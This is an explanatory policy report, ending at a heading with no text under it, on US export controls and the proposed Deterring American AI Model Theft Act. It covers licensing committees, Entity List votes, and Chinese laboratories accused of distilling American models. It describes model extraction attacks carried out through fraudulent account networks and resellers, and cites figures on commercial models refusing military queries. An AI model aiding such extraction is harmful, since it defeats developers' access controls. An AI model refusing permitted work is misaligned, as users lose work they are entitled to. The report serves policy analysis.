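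Kim calls that belief false. She says that the vast majority of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations, and that the chair departed from Defense's recommendation only when the facts or the regulations didn't support it. She is defending her own decisions, which outsiders can't check because the records are closed. It also seems odd that members were unanimous so often on a committee meant to resolve disagreements.

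GAO, the audit office of Congress, offers a possible explanation in *Export Controls* (2025). It reports that officials in the reviewing departments sometimes recommend denial just to start the dispute procedure, because BIS then has to share more of what it knows about the customer. BIS keeps many of its background reports on foreign companies on a classified site that only a few people in the other departments can open. Energy Department officials said they didn't always know a report existed. Officials who recommend denial to get more information may well change their minds after reading the file.

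GAO also reported a complaint, which Kim's account doesn't address, that BIS had removed licence conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed to. Defense officials identified seven such licences by chance, while looking up old licences as precedents for new ones. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said that the conditions on three of these only repeated promises the exporter had already made, and that those on the other two concerned items or uses that weren't part of the deal. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other departments before changing conditions.

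Such conditions would be the committee's most direct protection against model theft. In the Malaysian case, the departments might agree to approve the licence if the customer keeps the weights encrypted, gives only named staff access to them and allows the developer to inspect the site. Without those terms, the weights could be far easier to steal. BIS may have had good reasons for removing the conditions that GAO examined, but it is hard for Defense to rely on a compromise that Commerce can change afterwards.

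The argument for giving Commerce the final decision is that it knows the market. If a foreign buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere, a refusal hurts the American exporter without depriving the buyer. This can happen with AI models, since Chinese companies publish the weights of capable ones. The argument for Defense is that some mistakes are permanent, because an exporter can reapply the year after a refusal but nobody can recall model weights once a thief has copied them.

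The present system is a compromise between these positions, though it leans towards Commerce. Defense can't block a licence alone, but it can with two allies, whatever the chair decides. If the four departments split evenly, the Advisory Committee leaves the chair's decision in place, so Commerce needs only one ally when the chair has agreed with it. That seems reasonable for ordinary goods, but the case for treating an even split as a refusal is stronger for the weights of a frontier model, where military risk is the main reason for the control.

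But Commerce isn't always the more permissive department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 criticises the Biden administration for granting more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, and says BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. Yet in November 2026 critics were again attacking Commerce as too lenient. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026), in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, reported that the department had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

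### How many cases, and how quickly

Kim wrote in 2021 that about 1 per cent of licence applications traditionally reached the Operating Committee, and that departments appealed 5 to 10 per cent of its decisions to the Advisory Committee. BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023. At Kim's rates, about 380 of them would have gone to the Operating Committee and between 19 and 38 to the Advisory Committee.

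The true numbers may have been higher. Kim also reported that disputes over Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and Chinese military users increased substantially after rule changes in 2019 and 2020, because the new rules didn't make clear what officials should approve. A new licence requirement for AI models would probably also increase disputes at first. BIS's report for 2025 gives the total number of applications but not the number in dispute.

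BIS had to handle this growth without more licensing staff. GAO found that the part of BIS that processes licences had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023. BIS has since lost staff, and the average wait rose from 38 days in 2023 to 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* (2026). The wait may have grown partly because officials told licensing staff to suspend all processing soon after the Trump administration took office. The pause lasted for months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

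For 2025, BIS reports about 30,500 applications and an average of 62 days. It notes that this is well within the 90-day limit and close to the 60 days of 2024, although a government shutdown halted much of the work for 43 days. If BIS's figures are comparable from year to year, most of the slowdown since 2023 had happened by the end of 2024. Critics usually compare 2025 with 2023, which makes the new administration look responsible for all of it. BIS still took over 60 per cent longer per application in 2025 than in 2023, while processing about a fifth fewer applications.

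Exporters describe much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 per cent of respondents reported an average wait of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) also found applications that had been pending for one to two years. Among its respondents, 30 per cent thought that BIS largely kept to its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 per cent for the other export control agencies.

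These accounts don't necessarily contradict BIS. Its average covers only applications it finished in 2025, so one that has been pending for 18 months doesn't count until someone decides it. The companies in the surveys may also export more sensitive goods, or sell more to China, than the average applicant. The average could therefore be 62 days even with a large backlog of difficult cases, and an application to export a frontier model would surely be difficult.

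Checks on foreign customers explain little of the delay, because BIS completed only 54 before shipment in fiscal year 2025, compared with 1,786 afterwards. Critics put more blame on management. According to MarineLink, some BIS staff accused Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, of micromanaging it. Former officials made a similar complaint about the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

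Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, raised these complaints in a letter to both men, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July. She cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, and that Kessler might be causing delays by reviewing large numbers of documents himself. She also asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly. If they weren't, a disputed application would wait at the first level despite the timetable in the order.

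Congress may get better information about licensing delays from an audit. According to CongressDocket's summary, House bill H.R. 8289 would require GAO to review a full year of licensing decisions to see whether BIS met its legal deadlines and where applications stalled.

### The End-User Review Committee

The committee that manages the Entity List has the same four departments as members, plus the Treasury where appropriate, and Commerce chairs it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the committee's procedure. Any member department can propose a new entry, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all the members agree to wait.

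The committee can list a party if it has reasonable cause based on specific facts, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal.

Adding a party to the list takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. Suppose Defense proposes listing the hypothetical Beijing laboratory for its false accounts. If the Treasury isn't taking part, three of the four departments must agree. An even split sends the proposal up to the Advisory Committee, whereas an even split over a licence can end the matter. Once listed, the laboratory can ask in writing to be removed, but any one department can block the removal unless another department appeals and wins at a higher level. The laboratory itself can't use the ordinary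 appeal procedure in the EAR.

The same committee also manages a list of trusted foreign customers, who can receive certain items without individual licences. The voting rules for this list are reversed, so in both cases it is easier to restrict trade than to permit it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to add a customer but needs only a majority to remove one.

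The committee has become much less active. BIS added 465 entries to the Entity List in 2023 and 142 in 2025. Warren wrote on 29 July 2026 that it had added none since 9 October 2025, though in the same letter she asked why it had added only four in 2026. She also cited a June Reuters report that the government was holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks.

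It isn't clear who was holding them back. Warren's letter attributes the decision to BIS in one place and to the Trump administration in another. Commerce could delay a listing without winning a vote, because the 30 days begin only when the chair circulates a proposal, and the rules set no deadline for that. A political decision at the White House would have the same effect. Either way, the committee's low standard of evidence does little against a company that distils American models if officials with enough evidence choose not to act.

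### Decisions that bypass the Operating Committee

The Operating Committee can consider a case only after someone applies for a licence, and a laboratory that uses false accounts to access a model never applies. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the committee a new task, but the 1995 order gives it no power to investigate a theft or punish anyone for it.

BIS, not the Operating Committee, issues the export rules, after a separate review by other departments. On 16 November 2026, for example, it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Such a rule can lead to thousands of new licence applications, and the Operating Committee would see only those on which the departments disagreed.

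"Is informed" letters also bypass the Operating Committee. The End-User Review Committee can decide to notify a company individually instead of changing the public list, and its chair then drafts a letter for a deputy assistant secretary to sign. The Commerce Secretary, however, signed the letter that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Operating Committee becomes involved only if the company applies for a licence and the departments disagree about whether to grant it.

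## The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) on 15 April 2026, two months after OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying their models. The bill would require federal departments to identify the foreign companies responsible, publish their names and vote on restricting trade with them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, the day before the White House issued NSTM-4. According to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), members sent 22 bills to the full House that day, most of them about export controls.

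Michigan Public (2026) reported that Huizenga called model extraction attacks "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, argues that China can get around the chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own, and that the bill would close this loophole. That claim is too strong, because a distilled model also needs training and the bill would mostly punish distillation after the fact.

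### What counts as an attack

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) protects only "closed-source" models. A model qualifies if its American owner keeps the weights private, sets terms for its use and offers access through an interface the owner controls.

A model extraction attack is the unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

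- It gets round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to build or improve another model.

If the developer in the Beijing case refuses Chinese customers, as Anthropic does, and forbids anyone to train other models on its answers, the laboratory meets all three conditions. Its purpose is harder to prove because outsiders can't watch it train, so the bill lets officials infer purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the prompts, their concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic's public case against MiniMax relied heavily on evidence of this kind. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't help officials find out who sent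 the prompts.

Despite its title, the bill may not cover the theft of weights. Its opening statement of Congress's views lists weights among the things attackers acquire, but the definition requires "querying" the model, which an intruder who copies a file hasn't done. The definition also requires an intent to build or improve another model, whereas a thief may only want to run the stolen one. Existing export law fits weight theft better, since sending the file to Beijing is clearly an export.

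### Who counts as an attacker

The penalties apply to an "entity of concern", meaning a foreign person or organisation that meets any of three tests. The first is being located in a country of concern, or having its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters there. The second is acting under the direction or control of such an entity. The third is carrying out or attempting a model extraction attack. The countries of concern are China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia. The government can designate others from Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.

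The test based on conduct makes the list of countries much less important. A company in Paris with no Chinese connections becomes an entity of concern if it distils an American model without permission. A company in Chengdu is an entity of concern because of its address alone, but the bill does nothing to it unless officials find that it attacked a model or supplied the accounts used in an attack.

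A "fraudulent account network provider" is any foreign entity that knowingly and intentionally creates, sells, brokers or otherwise provides accounts that entities of concern use to get past a developer's location restrictions. The definition exempts services that do nothing more than disguise a user's location to help people in these countries speak freely online.

The bill handles independent resellers poorly. If a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners sells accounts to the Beijing laboratory, the first assessment may not cover it. That assessment is limited to providers that are also entities of concern, and the reseller may not be one, because it has no Chinese parent, sends no prompts and perhaps doesn't act under the laboratory's direction. Later assessments don't have this limit, so they could bring the reseller before the End-User Review Committee, but the blocking sanctions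 apply only to entities of concern. This is a serious weakness, because resellers supplied all three laboratories in Anthropic's February report.

### The Beijing laboratory under the bill

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, its deadlines would fall as follows. The table uses the committee's version, which puts the Commerce Department in charge.

| Latest date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
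| 30 June 2027 | Assessment of who has attacked American models and who has supplied accounts | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy |
| 30 July 2027 | Report to Congress, and public guidance on defences | Commerce, with the same departments |
| 30 July 2027 | Vote on additions to the Entity List | End-User Review Committee |
| None | Public list of attackers | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy |
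| None; optional | Blocking sanctions | The President |

In the first six months, Commerce would consult the developer, if willing, along with other companies and academic experts. The departments would then decide whether the laboratory had ever conducted an attack. They would also have to assess its methods, any material help from Chinese government agencies, and the economic and security consequences of successful attacks. The report to Congress would be unclassified, but Commerce could put sensitive evidence in a classified annex.

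A laboratory named in the assessment doesn't automatically go on the public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", which covers only those who conducted or directed attacks "in the past year". A laboratory that stopped in April 2026 would have been inactive for 14 months by the end of June 2027, so Commerce could probably name it to Congress but not add it to the list. An entry can stay on Commerce's website for up to five years. Account suppliers belong on the list only if they also conducted or directed an attack.

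The bill's Entity List provision requires a vote on entities identified through the "routine assessment", which covers attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. But the vote is due only 30 days after the deadline for the first assessment. If Commerce finished that assessment on 30 June, the compulsory vote would cover only attacks in July, which officials would have to detect and attribute by the end of that month. The vote would not cover the laboratory's attacks in 2026, however good the evidence.

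This is probably a drafting mistake. IAPS and Just Security describe the vote as covering all entities that the assessment process identifies, without this restriction. The End-User Review Committee could still list the laboratory under its existing rules, but its chair can delay such a vote indefinitely. A fixed deadline would have been the bill's best remedy for that delay, but as written it doesn't apply to the companies that American officials have already accused.

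When the committee votes, a majority decides, as it does now. The committee can also list affiliates in which the attacker owns at least 50 per cent, which makes it harder for the attacker to keep buying through a subsidiary. The bill doesn't require the committee to list anyone.

The President could go further under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act by freezing the laboratory's property in the United States and prohibiting transactions involving it. The bill doesn't waive that law's requirement to declare an emergency first, so it seems to add little to his existing powers. Blocking sanctions could stop an American developer from serving the laboratory, which an Entity List entry might not, but they would also disrupt legitimate business far more than an entry would. Just Security points out that they would affect payments and hosting, and would raise hard questions for American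 companies that have built products on a Chinese laboratory's published weights.

### From State to Commerce

The bill originally required the State Department to conduct the first assessment and publish the list of attackers, and the Commerce Department to consult the developers, report the findings to Congress and conduct the later assessments. Huizenga's own amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), gave State's tasks to Commerce. It also removed a phrase requiring the President to impose sanctions through the Secretary of State. The committee adopted the amendment by voice vote.

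The change makes sense administratively, since the department that collects the evidence would also make the finding. But it would give more influence to Commerce, which already chairs the End-User Review Committee and has added few companies to the Entity List in 2026. Commerce would also have to write the diplomatic strategy that the bill requires for working with allies against distillation, a task better suited to State.

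### Can these departments attribute an attack?

The bill requires Commerce to coordinate with "each agency that is a member" of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which means State, Defense and Energy. IAPS describes this as coordinating with the committee, but the bill gives the committee itself no task. Its chair has no role, and its voting and appeal procedures don't apply. The bill has no procedure for settling a disagreement about whether a laboratory is guilty, so Commerce would presumably decide.

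The Operating Committee would be poorly suited to investigating distillation. It has no investigators of its own, and it judges licence applications that already name the customer, whereas officials in a distillation case don't know who the customer is. The developer has payment details, internet addresses and prompts, but these may lead only to a reseller. To connect the reseller to a laboratory, officials might need the reseller's records, intercepted messages or an informant.

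The departments on the Operating Committee for Export Policy could help investigate model theft. Commerce knows many Chinese technology companies from its licensing work, and it includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has expertise in AI models. Defense includes the National Security Agency, which may be able to identify who is behind a network of accounts. State can ask Singapore's government for help with a reseller there. Energy's national laboratories have experts in large-scale computing who could examine a suspect model, though similarities between two models rarely prove that one learned from the other.

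The bill doesn't include the Justice Department or the FBI in the assessment, even though they investigate computer crime and can use the courts to compel an American company to produce records. It also leaves out the Treasury, which can trace payments, though the Treasury may take part in the later vote. Commerce could ask all three for help, but the bill doesn't require them to give it.

The bill also creates no power to demand evidence. Developers share information voluntarily, so they can hand over records about a competitor they fear and withhold records that would embarrass them. Even so, Commerce could compare records from several developers and notice, for example, that the same payment card appears in fraudulent accounts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

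The Act would have little funding. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would cost $35 million through 2031 and add work equivalent to five full-time employees, who would maintain platforms for sharing information and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention any new investigators, although Anthropic's February post alone concerned about 24,000 accounts. The budget analysts expected the bill to affect "very few" additional people and entities, which is plausible if five people do the work.

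Some of the other bills the Foreign Affairs Committee approved that day might help more. H.R. 7003 would let BIS appoint highly qualified experts, and H.R. 6322 would create rewards and protections for whistleblowers, who could include a reseller's employees. H.R. 8169 would speed up decisions on the Entity List, which might reduce the delays that H.R. 8283 does not address.

Another problem is that Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would both make the finding against the laboratory and vote on whether to list it. The vote can test whether listing is wise, but without independent voters it is unlikely to expose a mistake in the attribution.

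### Gaps that IAPS wants Congress to fill

IAPS supports the bill but thinks it leaves developers exposed to antitrust or privacy claims if they share customer data or warnings with one another. IAPS wants the departments to study these barriers to sharing as part of their assessment. Just Security suggests a quicker approach, based on what the government did for cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct legitimate sharing of security information, and Congress put a version of that protection into law the next year. A similar statement on distillation could come out before the study is finished.

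Information might also stay inside Commerce. The bill lets developers report attacks to that department confidentially, but it doesn't expressly allow Commerce to pass the reports on, as IAPS notes. Defense can't match a developer's account records with its own intelligence if it never sees them. The bill's text also doesn't require Commerce to send warnings back to developers, although the Congressional Budget Office says it does.

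The bill also lacks the declaration on trade-secret theft that IAPS wants. The institute's proposed wording would apply to every entity of concern that the assessments identify, including the Parisian company, even if it used its own name and took nothing a court would consider secret. Congress should narrow the definition of an attack before it adds this declaration.

A smaller complaint is that Commerce must update its report to Congress only once a year, for three years. IAPS cites a British government assessment that the capabilities of frontier models double every four months, so a yearly report could be three doublings out of date. IAPS proposes reporting at least annually for five years. The routine assessments have no end date, but after three years Congress would have no guaranteed way to learn their findings.

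IAPS would also bar federal agencies from using models developed by entities of concern, with exemptions for research and national security. Because every company headquartered in China is an entity of concern, this would exclude all Chinese models, including those from companies that never distilled anything. The ban therefore goes well beyond punishing distillation, though there may be good security reasons for it.

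### Terms of service, proof and research

Critics have objected to the bill's details more than its aim. Maldonado (2026) argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, that Congress should amend the bill and then pass it. She says federal sanctions shouldn't depend on companies' terms of service, which differ between providers, change often and forbid much that poses little security risk.

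The bill's defenders can reply that a breach of terms counts only if the customer is extracting capabilities to build or improve another model and the terms specifically prohibit this. The government also keeps its discretion over penalties. But the definition has no minimum scale and doesn't require deception. If the Parisian company pays under its own name and trains a small customer-service model on a few thousand answers, it may have committed a model extraction attack. The same conduct would become lawful under the bill if the developer permitted such training the following month.

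Maldonado proposes a better definition, which would require both intentional account fraud and systematic efforts to extract capabilities. It would still cover the Beijing laboratory and the campaigns that Anthropic described in February. It would not cover a company that openly distilled on a huge scale, but the developer would know that company's name and could close its account or sue.

She also objects that the government could publish a company's name on weak evidence, probably supplied by the company's American competitors. The bill sets no standard of proof for the public list, and it gives an accused company no right to see the evidence, reply before publication or ask for removal. The Entity List offers more protection, even though its standard of evidence is low.

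Just Security sees the list and the reports as an improvement in openness, because the evidence behind sanctions and Entity List decisions usually stays secret. An official finding could also establish how much distillation contributed to a particular model, which the companies' accusations haven't done. This is a good argument for the report to Congress but a weaker one for the list, because the list only has to display "information about" each attacker. Commerce can't publish a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, and the best evidence will often be confidential. Maldonado proposes a public summary of the evidence for each name that leaves out secret sources and methods. This would have few drawbacks and would let a wrongly accused company respond to the evidence.

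The risk to research is smaller. Maldonado wants an explicit exemption for academic work, security testing and open-source development. The bill already excludes work that the developer allows, through its terms or by express permission, and a test that only looks for flaws in a model isn't meant to train another one. American researchers can't be entities of concern, since the term covers only foreigners. But a university group in Toronto would meet the definition if it distilled an American model against the developer's terms to study the technique. Developers rarely object to such work, and the government would have little reason to punish it. Still, the group would depend on the goodwill of a company whose product it might be criticising, so Congress should add the exemption.

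Maldonado also wants Congress to distinguish in the bill between fraud and the US government's own retraining of models. The Defense Department wants models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military use, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98 per cent of operationally relevant military queries. Officials may therefore want to retrain models to remove the refusals, which she regards as quite different from fraud if the government obtained the models lawfully.

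### Where the bill stands

H.R. 8283 had apparently not become law by the start of December 2026. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was urging Congress to pass it as late as 15 November. No senator appears to have introduced a matching bill. H.R. 8283 will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

In June, Huizenga had tried to pass the bill faster by proposing to add all of it to the 2027 defence authorisation bill, an annual bill that often includes unrelated measures. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), put Commerce in charge throughout but kept the faulty wording on the Entity List vote.

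The attempt seems to have failed in the House. The House Rules Committee allowed members to offer only the amendments it had selected. *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments to the defence bill, includes only one under Huizenga's name, and it concerns missile technology for Australia and Britain. The House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the bill's passage on 23 July.

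The Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers can add provisions when they agree on a final text, so the failure in the House doesn't rule out this route entirely.

### A bill without penalties

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a different approach, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it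 from legitimate sharing between developers. The bill would also create a roundtable of government and industry representatives to work on using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

Harrigan told Johnson that China may prefer to stay six to twelve months behind and distil American models for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, then overtake the United States when American investment falters. If he is right, China has a strong incentive to continue, and guidance for American companies won't penalise it for doing so. But better defences can make distillation more expensive without anyone having to prove who is responsible. A developer that recognises a coordinated network of accounts can close them without knowing whether they belong to a laboratory in Beijing, a reseller in Singapore or someone else.

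Huizenga's bill would also give Commerce 210 days to publish guidance on detecting and preventing attacks. Congress could give that task to NIST and leave attribution to departments with intelligence sources. Maldonado similarly recommends that NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation set standards for detecting extraction, limiting abuse of API access and collecting evidence that can help identify an attacker.

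## Zhipu on the Entity List

BIS added Zhipu, a large Beijing AI developer that now also goes by Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025, more than a year before OpenAI and Anthropic published their accusations. Huizenga's bill provides for a vote on adding distillers to the same list. Zhipu makes the GLM models and has kept releasing models since being listed.

### The stated grounds

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) added ten companies in the Zhipu group, six of them in Beijing, to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. Its one-sentence reason is that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It names no military customer, project or model. It is more specific about the only other company it added, which was helping to develop machines for printing circuits in China's advanced chip factories.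 The End-User Review Committee published no evidence, so outsiders can't judge the case against Zhipu. The company said it "strongly disagrees" with the decision, according to Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion* (2025).

The House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), to which OpenAI had sent its memo, cited Zhipu as a precedent in an April 2026 report. The committee wanted Congress to direct BIS to evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for listing under the same authority. Zhipu is a good precedent for listing an AI laboratory, but a weak one for listing a company for distillation, because distillation isn't among the grounds for Zhipu's listing.

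For DeepSeek, the government could use the military ground instead. IAPS cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese army procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, which found that the army sought to use AI, including DeepSeek's models. IAPS offers no similar evidence about Moonshot or MiniMax.

### What a listing cuts off

Nobody may send the ten companies anything subject to the EAR without a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The effect on a laboratory depends on what it wants to buy.

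| Supply | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's most advanced chips | Small, because BIS already restricts them for all of China |
| Lesser chips, servers and spare parts subject to the EAR | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Unpublished US software and technology, including private model weights | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Computing rented in a data centre abroad | Probably none, if the operator only sells a service |
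| Open-weight models | None, because the EAR don't cover published software and technology |
| API access to an American model | Depends on whether an answer can be an item |

The less powerful chips are still useful. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese companies can lawfully buy Nvidia's L20 and L2, which fall just short of the controls. Since January 2026, BIS has also considered exports of the more powerful H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial. An unlisted laboratory can therefore buy L20s and has some chance of getting H200s, while Zhipu has almost no chance of getting either.

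The listing's effect on rented computing is less clear. The licence requirement applies when a listed company is a party to the transaction, so a Malaysian data centre that ordered new chips specifically for Zhipu might need a licence. If the chips were already in place, the operator would only be selling Zhipu a service. The House committee wrote in April that restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips through the cloud were "non-existent". BIS began to restrict that access in November, for all Chinese companies, not only listed ones.

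Whether the listing blocks Zhipu's API access to American models depends on what counts as an export, which is unsettled. If a model's answers are never items, which CNAS reported in June as roughly BIS's view, only the developer's own terms keep Zhipu out. If some answers count as software or technology, the listing restricts even everyday code that an unlisted civilian customer in China could usually receive without a licence. An American developer that knowingly sold Zhipu a coding assistant would then be taking a real legal risk.

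A listing also matters when weights are stolen, because a thief needs an export licence only where a lawful exporter would. Stealing otherwise unrestricted weights for Zhipu therefore violates a licence requirement, while stealing them for an unlisted laboratory in China does not. This is probably the best legal argument for listing a laboratory before it has stolen anything.

### Releases since the listing

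Zhipu said in January 2025 that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would "not significantly affect its business", according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. MLex predicted in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) that the listing would damage business confidence and Zhipu's work with foreign partners. Both predictions could be right, since a company can lose foreign partners and still build good models.

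By the end of September 2025, Zhipu had a new model that ran on chips from two Chinese designers, Cambricon and Moore Threads, according to a Chinese press report that the House committee cites. This is only modest evidence of independence from American hardware, because running a finished model on a chip is much easier than training one on it. Zhipu has since gone further by partly switching on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

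On 23 November 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). Zhipu claims that a new design lets it perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. Constantin calls GLM-5.4 a stopgap, because a much larger model was late.

Twenty-two months on the Entity List didn't stop Zhipu from building large models. It is much harder to tell whether the listing slowed the company, because nobody knows what Zhipu would have released if it could have bought American chips freely.

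### Why GLM-5.5 is late

Reuters reported on 26 November 2026, citing anonymous people familiar with the companies, that Zhipu and Moonshot were both having trouble with their next models. The table combines accounts from The Business Times and Constantin.

| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| On the Entity List | Since January 2025 | No |
| Next flagship model | GLM-5.5, about 3 trillion parameters, planned for November 2026 | Kimi K4 |
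| Computing | Own data centre with Chinese chips, partly running | Rents abroad to train its models; seeking more in Europe |
| Reported effect of safeguards against distillation | Partly to blame for the delay | Slowed its work |
| Possible effect of the new US computing limits | Release in the first quarter of 2027 or later | A year or more between major releases instead of six months, if it loses all overseas computing |

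The safeguards are the best-supported explanation for the delay so far. A source blamed them directly, and Moonshot, which isn't on the Entity List, had the same problem. Someone familiar with Moonshot said it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. If so, the safeguards work, but they also shift some of the distillation to other American companies' models.

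If the American companies are right, Moonshot had been persistent. In September, Anthropic linked it to more than 23 million exchanges with Claude, compared with 3.4 million in the February report. OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

If better safeguards delayed GLM-5.5, as the source says, then Zhipu was still counting on distillation nearly two years after BIS listed it, which is awkward for supporters of listing.

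Loss of computing power can't explain much of the delay yet. The new limits took effect on 19 November, only a week before the Reuters report, so they mainly threaten future releases. Moonshot's estimate that Kimi K4 would slip to around the middle of 2027 also assumes that it loses all overseas computing. The rule requires a licence only when a data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. But Moonshot has a lot to lose, since Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly crucial to developing Kimi K3.

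The listing itself is a poor explanation for a delay that appeared 22 months later, though it may have had indirect effects. Without it, Zhipu could have applied for H200s and perhaps trained GLM-5.5 sooner. But the listing also gave Zhipu a reason to move to Chinese chips early, which may now leave it less exposed than Moonshot to limits on overseas computing. Zhipu might have moved anyway, because Beijing has been pushing the whole industry towards domestic chips. And if the new limits threaten GLM-5.5 at all, Zhipu presumably still depends on some computing abroad, which the listing didn't take away.

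The delay may instead have an ordinary technical cause. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and large training projects run late for many technical reasons. People inside a company may prefer to blame American restrictions for a missed date. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

None of these three companies seems to have joined Zhipu on the Entity List by early December 2026. According to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), Reuters reported in June that in 2025 an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek and the other companies whose listings were held up, but that the administration was waiting to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A vote doesn't take effect until BIS publishes a rule, so Commerce can delay a listing even after the committee approves it.

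*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same Reuters report, gives more detail. One source said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. BIS gave no direct answer but said it routinely used many tools, including the Entity List, against bad actors. Philip Luck of CSIS said the list had not gone this long without an addition in more than ten years.

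The committee reportedly voted in 2025, before Anthropic published its account of the distillation campaigns. Distillation may have influenced the vote, since OpenAI was already complaining privately about DeepSeek, but the reports don't give the committee's reasons.

Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and listings in July, but by November he was pointing to the Commerce Department. He said that "Commerce has the pen" when discussing the delayed listing of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

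Commerce published that listing twelve days later. It added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce didn't say in the rule that any of them had done so. Commerce was therefore willing to list companies based on risk alone, at least when they were outside China.

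### Would listing the distillers help?

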